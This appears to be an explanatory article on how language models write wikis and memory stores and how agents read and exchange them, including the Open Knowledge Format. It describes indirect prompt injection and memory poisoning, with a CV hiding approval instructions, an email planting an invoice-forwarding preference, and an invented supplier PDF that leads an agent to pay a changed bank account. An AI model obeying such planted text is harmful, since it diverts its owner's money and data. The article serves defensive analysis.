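# Security of knowledge bases and memory stores that language models write and AI agents read

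## What is a knowledge store written by a language model?

A knowledge store is a lasting body of text that a language model writes and an agent later reads. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open files, search, send messages or make payments as well as answer questions. The store might be a wiki about a company's customers, a list of one user's preferences, or a file of notes on a software project. Offices have long kept records like these, but now a model writes them, often with nobody checking the result, and a program that can take actions reads them.

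Much of what goes into a store comes from web pages, emails, PDFs and the output of other programs. Some of that material is wrong, and some may come from people who want the agent to act against its owner's wishes.

### Why a model needs one

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them, so the model does not remember its users from one conversation to the next. All other information available to the model is in its context window, the limited-length block of text that the surrounding software passes to the model each time it requests output. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's replies so far and any tool results. A new session starts with a new window. Anthropic documents this for Claude Code, its programming agent. For a user's correction to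 carry over to a later session, something has to save it as text and put that text into the new window.

Long jobs run into the same limit within a single session. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, starts from the observation that one context window is far too small to hold everything an agent sees and learns while it is in use. Developers can still put the whole history in the window as long as it fits. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how models use what they know about a user, explains that the model then can't lose anything in a search but has to spread its attention over a lot of text.

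*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of model memory: memory held as tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), memory in the model's weights, and memory in its internal numerical states. Knowledge stores are the first kind. Anyone with access to the files can read, edit or copy them. This is convenient for the owner, but it also means that an attacker can change what the agent "knows" without modifying the model.

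### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives its context window as a single sequence of tokens. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this sequence has no structural boundary between instructions and data, so a sentence in a retrieved document can work as a command if it looks like one. The paper adds that when text from several sources shares a window, the model cannot reliably tell which source a given statement came from.

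Older software had a version of this problem and mostly solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Marking which part is data and training the model to favour the real instructions both help, but in his view they try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

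In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares language models to telephone networks. Callers could once control the network by whistling into the handset, because voice and control signals travelled on the same line. This stopped in the 1980s, when the phone system moved the control signals to a separate channel. The fix is hard to copy inside a model because people use a model to read a document and work out what to do about it, whereas a telephone switch never needed to understand the conversation.

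### From retrieval to a written store

The usual way to give a model access to documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software splits the documents into passages and searches for the ones that best fit a question. It can match words, or it can compare vectors, which are lists of numbers that a second model computes for the question and each passage so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software puts the few best matches (the "top k") into the context window, and the model answers from them. Passages that rank even slightly lower are left out. In plain RAG, the model writes nothing to the store, and the passages remain the original author's words.

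In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) objects that with RAG the model has to rediscover everything for each question. He proposes that the model instead read each source once and work it into an LLM wiki, a set of linked text pages that it keeps current. The original documents stay unchanged in a separate folder, and another file contains the rules for maintaining the pages. To find something, the agent reads an index with a one-line summary of each page and opens the pages that look relevant. Karpathy reports that this works surprisingly well with around a hundred sources and some hundreds of pages. Jones (2026) runs such wikis for agents that help her plan conferences. In *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory*, she expects larger wikis to benefit from vector search as well.

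Wikis of this sort can grow quickly. The technology journalist Casey Newton reports in *An LLM wiki changed how I work* that his wiki, which he started from his newsletter's archive, had more than 1,440 pages after just over a month. Its page on Meta is over 12,000 words long. He reads the pages to refresh his memory before he writes or records, and opens the original sources at the same time in case the model has made something up.

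A memory store holds short entries about users, tasks or past runs, which the system keeps from one session to the next. Many of these systems find entries with the same vector comparison that RAG uses. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes how such a system uses its store. Before a session, the system retrieves entries that fit the user's request and adds them to the context window. After the agent has done its work, the system writes new entries from the record of the session. The user doesn't have to ask for an entry or know that it exists.

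The harm a bad entry can do depends partly on what it contains. Dash and colleagues distinguish facts, records of past attempts, and procedures, which are step-by-step instructions that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. They rate procedures as the higher-impact target because a procedure directly governs what the agent does.

The software loads notes files at the start of every session, whatever the task, without searching for them. Claude Code has instruction files, which users write or ask the model to draft, and notes that the model keeps on corrections, preferences and ongoing work. For the model's notes, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and the agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. A line near the top of that index therefore reaches the agent in every session, whereas an entry in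 a vector-searched memory reaches it only if the entry resembles the request.

These categories overlap. Claude Code's own notes have an index, like a wiki, and a wiki with vector search behaves much like a memory store. Many stores are ordinary files, so an owner can package one as a bundle for another system to read. The Open Knowledge Format is one convention for doing this.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

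Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads as data, so that the model follows them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the system reads the CV.

An injection of this kind works while the text is in the model's context window. The harm can last longer, for example if the agent has already sent an email, but the next session starts without the injected text unless someone gives the agent the same document again.

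In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false fact or hostile instruction into the store, where it can affect later sessions. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email containing the false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, even after the email has left the context window.

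Attackers often combine the two by using prompt injection to poison the store. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists direct or indirect prompt injection as the way an adversary plants memories. But poisoning doesn't require text that looks like a command. Dash and colleagues describe attacks that plant a plausible false statement of the kind the agent is instructed to save, which a filter looking for suspicious commands would not catch.

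Poisoning requires more from the attacker than injection does. According to Dash and colleagues, the attacker must get the agent to write to memory, control what it writes, and have the entry reappear in a later session and influence what the agent does there. Any of these steps can fail. But one successful write may be enough, whereas an injected instruction must be in the context window each time it is to work.

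This also makes the published success rates easy to misread. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the store contains the planted content or a paraphrase of it. Yang and colleagues measure the agent's behaviour only in sessions after the one in which the poison arrives. An attack can have a high success rate by the first definition and a low one by the second, so a rate means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to writing, retrieval or action.

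In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. These attacks may also go unnoticed for a while, since their effects can appear weeks later.

### Four roles, and what the reader assumes

Every case so far has the same four parts: a source, a writing model, a store, and a reading agent. The writing model turns some of the source, such as a web page or an email, into an entry. The store keeps the entry, and the reading agent later receives it in its context window. The write path runs from the source to the store, and the read path runs from the store to the agent.

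Yang and colleagues put the cycle into two formulas, which show where the trouble lies. Let Mₜ stand for the contents of memory after session t, τₜ for the full record of that session (including any document the agent read), and xₜ for the user's request. Then:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

U is whatever the system does to update its memory, and ρ is whatever it does to retrieve from it. The retrieved text, cₜ, goes into the context window with the request. A document from an earlier session does not appear in the second formula, so its content can reach the later agent through memory only if U stored it. If U stored a claim without recording who made it, ρ cannot retrieve that information.

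The writing model and the reading agent may well be the same model in different sessions, but the later session has none of the earlier one's context and only the entry to go on. For any store, it therefore matters what the reader assumes about the writer. An agent that simply acts on an entry behaves as if the writing model copied its source correctly, the source was honest and in a position to know, and perhaps somebody checked. Dash and colleagues find that current agents treat retrieved entries as trusted knowledge, and that current systems have no robust means of tracking provenance, the record of where an entry came from, who or what wrote it and who checked it.

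Anthropic says that the model treats notes files as context rather than as enforced configuration, and that a user who needs to be certain an action is blocked should use a script that runs regardless of what the model decides. This advice is sensible, but it concerns whether the agent will obey a note, not whether it should. Claude Code can record when a memory file was written, which helps the agent judge whether a fact is out of date but doesn't show who first asserted it.

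A piece of text can inform an agent, and it can also have authority, which is the power to direct what the agent does. Newton's wiki informs him, but he goes to the original sources before he says anything in public. An agent could do the same if the store kept links to its sources and the developer had built the agent to follow them. Otherwise, a sentence stored as information can end up determining what the agent does.

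### An invented example: the supplier's PDF

In an invented example, a manufacturer uses a purchasing assistant, an agent that reads suppliers' documents, answers questions from staff and schedules payments up to a set limit. The assistant keeps an LLM wiki with one page per supplier, covering contacts, prices, delivery terms and how to handle invoices. The company requires someone to phone the supplier on the number already on file before any money goes to a new bank account.

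In March, a PDF arrives with updated terms from a supplier, Tarn Fixings, mostly about delivery times. One paragraph misstates how the manufacturer confirms a change of bank details. It describes an exchange of emails with an address printed in the PDF and doesn't mention a phone call. Before the session ends, the assistant reads the PDF and updates the Tarn Fixings page, including the email procedure under "Payments".

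In June an invoice from Tarn Fixings arrives with a new account number. In a fresh session, the assistant opens the index, then the supplier's page, where it finds the procedure. It writes to the address, receives a confirmation and schedules the payment.

The PDF is the source, the assistant in March is the writing model, the wiki is the store, and the assistant in June is the reading agent. The paragraph is a false description of a procedure and contains no command. It gained authority when the assistant filed it where procedures are kept. The outcome could have been different if the assistant had left the paragraph out in March, overlooked the page in June, or compared the page with the company's own rule before paying.

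We can't yet tell whether anyone attacked the company. A fraudster may have altered the PDF on its way to the manufacturer, or a clerk at Tarn Fixings may have copied the paragraph from another customer's terms. In a variant of the story, the PDF may have been correct and the model may have garbled it while summarising. The sentence on the wiki page could be exactly the same in all three cases, and the assistant has only that sentence in June, so it can't tell which one happened.

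## How does a model write and update the store?

Karpathy published the LLM wiki in April 2026 as a short text that people paste into their own agent, which works out the details with them. The text covers the whole write path in plain steps, and other developers have built on it. Nous Research, for example, includes the pattern in its Hermes agent as a skill, which is written instructions that the agent loads for one kind of task. In Nous Research's *Karpathy's LLM Wiki*, the human picks the sources and directs the analysis, and the agent summarises, files, cross-references and keeps the pages consistent.

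### Sources, pages and schema

Karpathy keeps the sources, the wiki pages and the schema separate. The sources can be articles, papers, images or data files, and the model never changes them. The model writes all the wiki pages: summaries of single sources, pages about particular people, organisations or ideas, comparisons, and an overview. The schema is a file that sets out the page layout and the steps for each operation. In Claude Code, it would be the instruction file, CLAUDE.md.

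The schema has more authority than any page, because it directs how the model works from then on. Karpathy expects the user and the model to revise it together, so the model partly writes its own instructions.

Besides the index, the wiki has a log, to which the model adds a dated line for each operation. Karpathy's sample line also gives the operation and the title of the source, but not the pages the model changed. An owner can look up those changes if the folder is a repository in git, a version-control system, and the owner saves a version after each operation.

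### Ingest, query and lint

The user puts a source in the source folder and tells the model to process it. In Karpathy's example, the model reads the source, discusses the main points with the user, writes a summary page, updates the index, revises relevant existing pages, and adds a line to the log. Processing one source may change 10 to 15 pages. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and read the updates, but notes that others could process many at once with less supervision. A commenter under Karpathy's text, distorx, describes a wiki of about 7,500 notes on a fleet of servers, which scheduled scripts and an agent keep current without the owner's involvement.

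During ingest, the model restates the source several times in its own words. This is probably safest on the summary page, which covers a single document that the reader can identify. On a page about a company or a person, the model blends new material with material from earlier sources, so a reader can trace a sentence to its source only if the model attaches a reference. Karpathy asks for citations when the model answers questions, but he leaves the format of the pages to each user. The one-line summary in the index has little room for a reference.

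To answer a query, the model searches the wiki for relevant pages, reads them and writes an answer with citations. Karpathy suggests filing good answers back into the wiki as new pages, so that useful comparisons aren't lost in the chat history. Later queries can then draw on the model's own inferences. If a filed answer cites other wiki pages, a reader has to follow at least two links to reach a source, and the second link may be missing.

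Karpathy calls a periodic check of the wiki linting, after the tools that check code for common mistakes. The model looks for contradictions between pages, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that no other page links to, missing cross-references, and gaps that a web search could fill. The list doesn't include checking claims against the original documents, so a false claim that several pages repeat consistently would pass. The model may even mistake a recent false document for an update.

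Another commenter, hmbseaotter, has the model grade each contradiction during ingest. The model flags milder ones on the page without stopping the ingest, but a serious one stops it until the owner resolves the contradiction. A script that doesn't use a model also blocks saving the new version while any page has a contradiction marked serious and unresolved. This is a sensible precaution, though the script can't catch contradictions that the model missed or didn't grade as serious.

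### A wiki compiled for benchmark questions

Karpathy gives no measurements. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, built a full system at Tencent's WeChat and tested it on questions whose answers need facts from several passages. For each passage, the system works as follows:

1. The model picks up to five existing pages that the passage bears on.
2. It writes new or revised pages, links and index entries.
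3. Code checks the structure, for example for links to pages that don't exist. A model checks whether the cited sources support the facts and whether related pages conflict.
4. The system records any errors in an "Error Book", together with their causes and a rule for avoiding each one. The open rules go into the prompt for later passages.
5. Code repairs the structural errors, and the system applies the update.

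The model repairs unsupported facts and contradictions periodically, so an unsupported fact can stay in the wiki for a while after the system has detected it. The Error Book is also a small store, and its rules act as instructions each time the model writes.

For one benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model compiled 3,440 passages into 5,825 knowledge pages, with another 6,840 pages for the sources. Every knowledge page has the same layout: dates and alternative names, a one-line summary, key facts, links to related pages, and related sources. The paper's full example, a page about a sixteenth-century German prince, has half a dozen facts and, under a separate heading, two sources. The facts have no individual references, so a reader who doubts one has to check both sources. The references lead to digests, which are short versions of the source paragraphs, and the system stores the original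 articles alongside them. A model verifies facts against the digests, so an error in a digest could go undetected.

The wiki outscored its rivals on all three question-answering benchmarks that Ming and colleagues used. They took 500 questions from each benchmark and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On MuSiQue, where every system had its lowest score, the wiki scored 0.739 and the best rival, a graph-based retrieval system called LightRAG, scored 0.659. The wiki's lead was 0.064 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and only 0.020 on HotpotQA.

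Being able to keep searching and reading contributed more to the gain than the compiled wiki pages did, although the two work together. When Ming and colleagues gave the same agent plain passages instead of wiki pages, its score fell by 0.061 to 0.070. When they kept the wiki but allowed only one search and one round of reading, the score fell by 0.117 to 0.138.

The wiki was also best overall on a fourth benchmark, AuthTrace, which uses the writings of five Chinese prose authors. But on questions about a single document, it scored 76.0%, against 78.3% for HippoRAG 2, another graph-based system. Ming and colleagues explain that compiled pages restate the original and can omit its fine details.

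The Error Book also shows some of what goes wrong during writing. Across the four wikis, malformed source references made up 19% to 29% of the detected errors, and unsupported facts made up 6% to 13%. Another 2% to 4% were changes to pages that the model had not selected in the first step. These figures don't show what proportion of pages contain a mistake.

### Writing search results back

In Karpathy's version, the user chooses most of what goes into the wiki. *Knowledge Compounding* (Wen and Ku, 2026) describes Qing Claw, a system that connects the wiki to web search, so text can enter the store without anyone choosing it. A coordinating agent receives the questions and passes work to specialised agents. Only one of these, the wiki expert, may write to the wiki.

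The system first turned a PDF handbook about OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, into one summary page, three pages on people and things, and five on concepts. It was then asked four questions about OpenClaw's developer. The wiki expert filed its first answer as a new page. The model inferred that it should do this from a general paragraph in its prompt, since the code contained no specific instruction to do so. Answering the second question required little more than that page.

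The third question repeated the second after a restart. This time the system found the wiki insufficient, searched the web and retrieved six facts that the wiki lacked (five are recorded as stored in the table of results). The wiki expert read the developer's existing page, merged the new facts in date order and overwrote the page. For the fourth question, on a different part of the developer's career, the system needed to read only one file.

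On this route, the search agent reports a fact from the web, the coordinating agent combines the results for the user, and the wiki expert works them into a page. Any of the three can drop the web address or restate a site's claim as fact.

The system's rules also make a stored mistake harder to catch. The wiki expert must answer a repeated question from the existing page and must not process a recorded file twice. The coordinating agent may not search the web until the wiki expert has reported that the wiki lacks the answer. These rules save work when the page is right, but little in them prompts the system to recheck a page that is wrong.

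The four questions used 47,000 tokens. Wen and Ku estimate that ordinary RAG would have used 13,600, and in their 30-day projections the wiki never uses fewer tokens than RAG. They argue that the extra tokens produce pages that last. Four questions are enough to show how write-back works, but too few to measure how often the stored facts are right.

### Which parts the reading agent uses

The model that maintains a wiki writes its page names, summaries and index as well as its pages, and an agent that reads the wiki depends on all of them. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, Cochran (2026) tested how much the agent's route to the pages matters, using a 709-page wiki that a model maintains. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs.

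Cochran compared four versions of a wiki with identical page text. The first was the original, with its large index. The second moved the notes on recent activity out of the index, the third also added a one-line summary to every page, and the fourth also added a keyword search that returns titles and summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 40 questions with each version, twice under each of three conditions, for a total of 960 runs. The conditions were following a set protocol, searching freely, and starting with the index or search results already in its prompt.

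The full redesign hardly changed answer quality. A second model, GPT-5, scored answers from the original wiki at an average of 6.30 out of 8 and those from the redesign at 6.32, a difference well within the margin Cochran had set in advance. The cost per answer fell by 30% under the set protocol, 34% with free search and 58% with preloading.

The cost result is better supported than the quality result. Cochran graded a sample of the answers himself, and his agreement with GPT-5 was a kappa of 0.23 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), far below the 0.60 he had required. GPT-5 also graded the redesign 0.18 points lower on correctness and completeness taken together. The study covers one wiki and one answering model.

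In the pilot, the agent never opened the 150-kilobyte index. It guessed from the question where a page would be and read that page directly, so it would have missed a warning that the owner had placed only in the index.

Cochran also summarises his earlier comparison of a wiki of this kind with ordinary RAG. The wiki was better at combining several papers but used about 21 times as many tokens per query. Its citations also seemed to support its claims better, but he could no longer establish that advantage after checking the automatic scoring against human annotators.

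### How products write memories

Product memories come mainly from conversations and work sessions. The simplest way to create one is for the user to ask. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* gives the example of a user who asks Claude Code to remember that certain tests need a local database. The model saves this in its own notes, or in the instruction file CLAUDE.md if the user asks for that. In both cases the user is the source, even if the model chooses the wording.

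By default, Claude Code also saves notes without being asked. The model writes down build commands, debugging insights, style preferences and working habits, keeping what it judges would be useful in a future conversation. Anthropic does not describe a similar check on where the information came from, so the model might save a build command from a stranger's documentation as readily as one from the user. The notes are plain text files that the user can read, edit or delete at any time.

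Outside text can also reach the instruction file through the `/init` command, which makes the model examine a project and draft a CLAUDE.md for it. If the project already has instruction files for other programming agents, the model works the relevant parts into the draft. When the user has downloaded the project, Claude Code then loads someone else's instructions in every session. People can record the source of these instructions in a block comment, but Claude Code removes block comments from CLAUDE.md before passing the text to the model. The agent sees the comment only if it opens the file with its reading tool.

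According to a May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memories*, the company's programming agent, Codex, can write memories from past sessions, but the feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a session has been idle for some time, then extracts useful material from it in the background. It skips short-lived sessions and removes secrets. A separate step consolidates memories across sessions, and the user can assign a different model to each step.

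The model restates the material again when it consolidates memories. It might combine a user's remark from one session with something the agent found on a web page in another, and a reader could trace the combined entry only if it kept links to both. Codex stores supporting evidence from earlier sessions, which the owner can check. But OpenAI advises users to treat the memory files as generated state and not to rely on manual edits as their main way to control them, presumably because Codex may rewrite the files.

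Codex has a setting that excludes sessions from memory if they used web search or connected outside tools. This also excludes whatever the user said in those sessions, but it doesn't require a model to judge which text to trust. OpenAI's examples of outside context don't mention local files, so text from a PDF that someone had already downloaded might still reach the memory.

Chronicle, an optional Codex feature, widens the range of possible sources by building memories from what is on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* advises users to pause it before meetings or when they view sensitive content. A screen also shows emails and web pages that other people wrote, which the user may never have meant to give to the agent.

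### Compaction

When a session grows long, the software can replace the working history with a shorter summary that the model writes. This process, called compaction, can lose information before anything reaches the store. Before compaction, the context window contains a document's text as the output of a file-reading tool. Afterwards, whatever remains of the document is part of the model's own summary. If the agent then saves a note, it may be working from that summary and not from the document.

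User instructions can disappear in the same way. If a user says, "Don't act on this document until Priya has checked it," the summary could keep the document's main points but omit the request. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back into the session. It reloads instruction files in subfolders only when it next reads a file there. Instructions that the user gave only in conversation may be lost, so Anthropic advises adding them to CLAUDE.md.

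### The supplier's PDF, step by step

The invented PDF from Tarn Fixings goes through most of these steps. The table follows the paragraph about bank details from its arrival in March. It also adds an event to the example, in which a member of staff asks in April how the company checks new bank details for each supplier.

| Step | Text in the store | What leads back to the PDF |
|---|---|---|
| The company saves the PDF | The paragraph as it arrived | This is the original |
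| The assistant writes a summary page | "Tarn Fixings describes our check on new bank details as an exchange of emails." | The page names the PDF, and the sentence names the supplier |
| The assistant updates the supplier's page | "Payments: confirm new bank details by email", with the address | A list of sources at the foot of the page includes the PDF among older documents |
| The assistant updates the index | "Tarn Fixings: contacts, prices, delivery terms, payment procedure" | Nothing |
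| The assistant files its answer to the April question | A table with "email" in the row for Tarn Fixings | A link to the supplier's page |

The summary page reports what a supplier claims about the company's procedure. The damage happens when the assistant writes the same content on the supplier's page as the procedure itself. It can do this without breaking any rule of its schema, since it keeps directions for handling invoices on supplier pages.

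A lint in May might not help. Other suppliers' pages may call for a phone check, but two suppliers can have different procedures without contradicting each other. If the company's own rule has a page in the wiki, the model could notice the conflict, but it could also conclude that the March document is newer and that the rule needs updating.

Compaction could have removed the attribution even earlier. If the PDF was long and the software shortened the session before the assistant wrote any pages, the summary page itself might contain the procedure with no mention of who described it.

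In June, an employee could still work out most of this from the log, the version history and the saved PDF, but the assistant reads only the index and the supplier's page.

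## How do knowledge bundles pass from one system to another?

The invented Tarn Fixings page is a text file in a folder. The manufacturer could send that folder to an outside bookkeeping firm, whose agent would need to know how the files are arranged to read them properly. In *Introducing the Open Knowledge Format*, McVeety and Hormati (2026), who lead data engineering teams at Google Cloud, proposed a common arrangement on 12 June. The Open Knowledge Format (OKF) is meant to let different systems exchange LLM wikis. They argue that existing wikis look alike but have no shared rules for which fields a page should have or what a given filename means.

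### The files in a bundle

An OKF bundle is a directory of markdown files, which are plain text with simple marks for headings and links. Each file describes one concept, which can be anything the writer wants to record, such as a database table, a business metric or a runbook (the steps for handling an incident). The file's path, without the ".md" ending, serves as the concept's identifier, so nobody has to assign one. Each file starts with a short header in YAML, a notation for names and values that software can read without interpreting the prose. The header may include a title, a description, tags, a date and the address of the thing described. Only the `type` field is required, and its value can be any text.

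A minimal file for the manufacturer's wiki, saved as `suppliers/tarn-fixings.md`, could look like this:

```
---
type: Supplier
---

# Tarn Fixings

Payments: confirm new bank details by email.
See also [our payment rules](/rules/payments.md).
```

The file's identity is `suppliers/tarn-fixings`. The link records that two pages are related, but an agent has to work out how they are related from the surrounding sentence. The file meets every requirement of the format, but nothing in it shows that the payment line came from a supplier's PDF.

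OKF reserves two filenames, `index.md` and `log.md`, for the index and log of Karpathy's design. Both files are optional. *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* (2026), an independent review, notes that OKF has no counterpart to his schema, the file of rules for maintaining the wiki. The bookkeeping firm's agent would therefore receive the pages without the rules that the manufacturer's assistant followed when writing them. It would lack, for instance, the rule that directions for handling invoices go on supplier pages.

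The same review notes that OKF has no separate slot for instructions to an agent. A bundle can still include them, because a file of instructions needs only a `type` to count as an ordinary concept, and Google's own examples of concepts include playbooks and runbooks. Bundles can therefore contain procedures, which Dash and colleagues rated a higher-impact target for poisoning than facts.

### Writers and readers who know nothing of each other

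One of the format's design principles is that the producer, which writes the bundle, and the consumer, which reads it, are independent. McVeety and Hormati give the examples of a person writing a bundle by hand for an agent and a language model writing one that another model queries. Either side can replace its tools without consulting the other, as long as the files follow the format.

This helps compatibility, but it raises a security concern because an agent can use the files without any information about who or what wrote them. Somebody at the manufacturer probably knows which assistant maintains the wiki and what sort of documents it reads, but the bookkeeping firm has only the files. PPC Land, a marketing news site that has followed OKF closely, points out that the format has no authentication, access control or signatures, and calls it an indirect prompt-injection surface "by construction".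 That is fair, but it applies equally to any other folder of text that an agent reads. OKF makes it easier for an agent to use a stranger's folder.

The developers addressed part of the problem in July. In *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust*, McVeety and Hormati (2026) observe that someone is accountable for a page written by a person, but not for ten thousand concepts that an agent generates overnight. They also expect agents to write the most valuable bundles continuously, for other agents to read. Version 0.2 therefore added optional header fields for a page's sources, checks and expiry date.

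### Why readers must tolerate unknown fields and broken links

The specification requires consumers to accept unknown types. OKF-Schema, the documentation of a stricter outside tool, quotes two more rules: consumers should not reject a document for unknown header fields, and they should keep those fields when they save the file again.

This rule is useful because nobody registers types centrally. Without it, a producer who made up the type "Supplier" might find that most readers refused the file. The rule also lets the format grow, since software built for version 0.1 can open a newer bundle and leave the new fields alone. It may also discourage producers from inventing header values. pkg.go.dev's *okf* (2026), which documents a package for turning a technical specification into a bundle, gives this tolerance as the reason for adding a field only when it is trustworthy and never making up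 a value to fill a gap.

Links break because a file's path serves as its identity. Renaming a file changes that identity, so links to the old path stop working. Links also break when someone copies one folder out of a larger bundle. If one missing page made a bundle unusable, few bundles would still work after a reorganisation.

This tolerance also creates risks, though. If the manufacturer exports only its `suppliers` folder, the link to the payment rules breaks, and the bookkeeping firm's agent continues with the line about email but without the page that contradicts it. And because consumers keep unknown fields, a sentence in a field that no program uses could pass through several systems before it reaches an agent that reads the raw file.

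A recipient can still be strict about what its own agent uses. OKF-Schema lets the owner of a bundle define the permitted fields for each type and reject all others. docs.rs' *okf 0.2.5*, an independent toolkit in the Rust programming language, loads a bundle even if some files are faulty and reports the faults. It also has a separate check that fails if any links are broken, which would catch the missing payment rules. Neither tool would flag the payment line itself, because its structure is valid.

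### The enrichment agent

Google released an example producer, the enrichment agent, along with the first version. The agent writes a bundle in two passes. In the first pass, it goes through a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and drafts a concept file for every table and view (a saved query that works like a table). In the second pass, a language model crawls documentation on the web and adds citations, column details, and join paths, which describe how to combine one table with another.

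According to *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)*, the operator supplies the starting addresses, caps the number of pages and restricts the crawl to a list of allowed sites. These limits keep the agent off arbitrary websites, but they don't help if an allowed site contains misleading text, for example because it accepts public contributions. The second pass also works on the files from the first, so outside text can end up in a page that began as a description of the company's own table.

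McVeety and Hormati present the agent as a proof of concept, and people can produce OKF without it. Since version 0.2, the agent has filled in the source fields as it writes, which should at least make it easier to see what the second pass changed.

### Git repositories, archives and websites

People probably share most bundles through git, since a bundle is just a directory. A recipient who copies the whole repository also gets its history, with each past change and the account that saved it. Colleagues can also review a proposed change before accepting it. The history doesn't necessarily show where information came from. If the manufacturer's assistant saves all its work under one account, the history shows when the payment line appeared and that the assistant wrote it, but someone still has to find the PDF the line came from.

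The manufacturer could also send the files as an archive. The bookkeeping firm would then have a copy of the files as they were when they were archived, and it would have their history only if the manufacturer kept a `log.md`. If the manufacturer corrects the page in July, the firm's copy stays wrong until somebody sends a new one.

A bundle published on a website can reach readers the publisher doesn't know about. specification.website's *Open Knowledge Format (OKF) bundle* describes several ways to help agents find a bundle, including an entry in a public catalogue of AI resources and a link in `llms.txt`, a file that lists a site's contents for language models. It also advises publishers not to infer who wrote or verified a page from a maintainer's approval. A maintainer who accepts a change to a repository may have checked only the formatting.

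### Google's catalogue and its access rules

A bundle in a git repository has permissions separate from those on the company's databases, and every agent has to know where to find it. Google's alternative is Knowledge Catalog, a service in which companies keep descriptions of their data. It could import OKF bundles from launch day, and Google documented the procedure in August. According to PPC Land, an administrator first creates an entry group to hold the bundle. A command-line tool called `kcmd` then creates an entry for each concept and stores the prose separately from the header fields. Google's sample bundle of nine concepts became 17 entries because the index files and the log also get entries.

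Access depends on the entry group, which Google Cloud's *About metadata in Knowledge Catalog* defines as the administrative and security boundary. Reading entries requires a viewer role, and creating or changing them requires an editor role. Entries inherit their group's permissions, so an agent receives only what its own identity may read (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud maps OKF bundles into Knowledge Catalog*).

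This is safer than attaching an archive to an email, since a stranger without the editor role can't write to the catalogue directly. But the rules only control who may read and write, so a false page can still arrive by an authorised route. Google suggests that companies push the bundle to the catalogue automatically after every change to the repository. If the assistant has saved the email procedure on the Tarn Fixings page, the next push will publish it with valid credentials. A push updates entries but doesn't delete them, so if the owner deletes a page from the repository, somebody also has to delete its entry from the catalogue.

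When an agent retrieves entries, according to PPC Land, one request returns the text of up to ten concepts but leaves out the structured fields, and the agent has to make a second request to see the recorded sources and checks. It also can't search the catalogue by the details of those two fields. An agent built to save time or tokens might well make only the first request. It would then have the prose and any footnotes in it, but no record of whether anyone had checked the page.

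Accounts differ on how much of the header is transferred. PPC Land describes 13 fields that cover all of version 0.2, including one for anything the catalogue doesn't recognise. *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)*, updated in October, describes a connector that carries only seven fields, which include the sources but not the record of who verified the page. It also reports that links between pages lead nowhere once they are in the catalogue, and that Google's documentation calls the connector untested beyond a 14-file demonstration. The two accounts may describe different releases of the tool. A company that plans to rely on the verification record should check whether it reaches the catalogue.

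### Moving memories between assistants

Memories are text too, so people can move them without a shared format. Claude Code keeps its notes in files that their owner can copy, and its `/init` command brings in instructions written for other agents. If users can't access an assistant's memories directly, they can ask it to list what it remembers and paste the list into another assistant.

The pasted list may be the riskier of these routes. The first assistant restates its entries once more, probably without their sources, and the second receives them in a message from the user. If one entry is a false preference that came from a stranger's email, the second assistant has no reason to doubt that it is the user's own. The user could catch it by reading the list first, but is unlikely to read a long list of mostly familiar facts closely.

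A few developers have begun to keep agent memory in OKF. *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* mentions MCP Memory, which stores an agent's memories as OKF files and adds a search index. Such a store is already a bundle, so its owner can pass it on by any of the routes above.

### How far is OKF in use?

When OKF came out, Google had written all the software that produced or read it. Outside developers have since added checkers, a publishing engine, a tool for signing pages, and libraries for several programming languages, such as NuGet's *OKF4net 0.5.0*. It is harder to show that many people use these tools. For example, no other published package depended on the Go package that avoids invented values.

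GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, can overstate interest in OKF. PPC Land counted about 8,600 in August for the repository that then held the format, but *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* explains that this repository contains a whole Google toolbox. The format's own repository, which Google opened in August, had 683 stars on 3 October.

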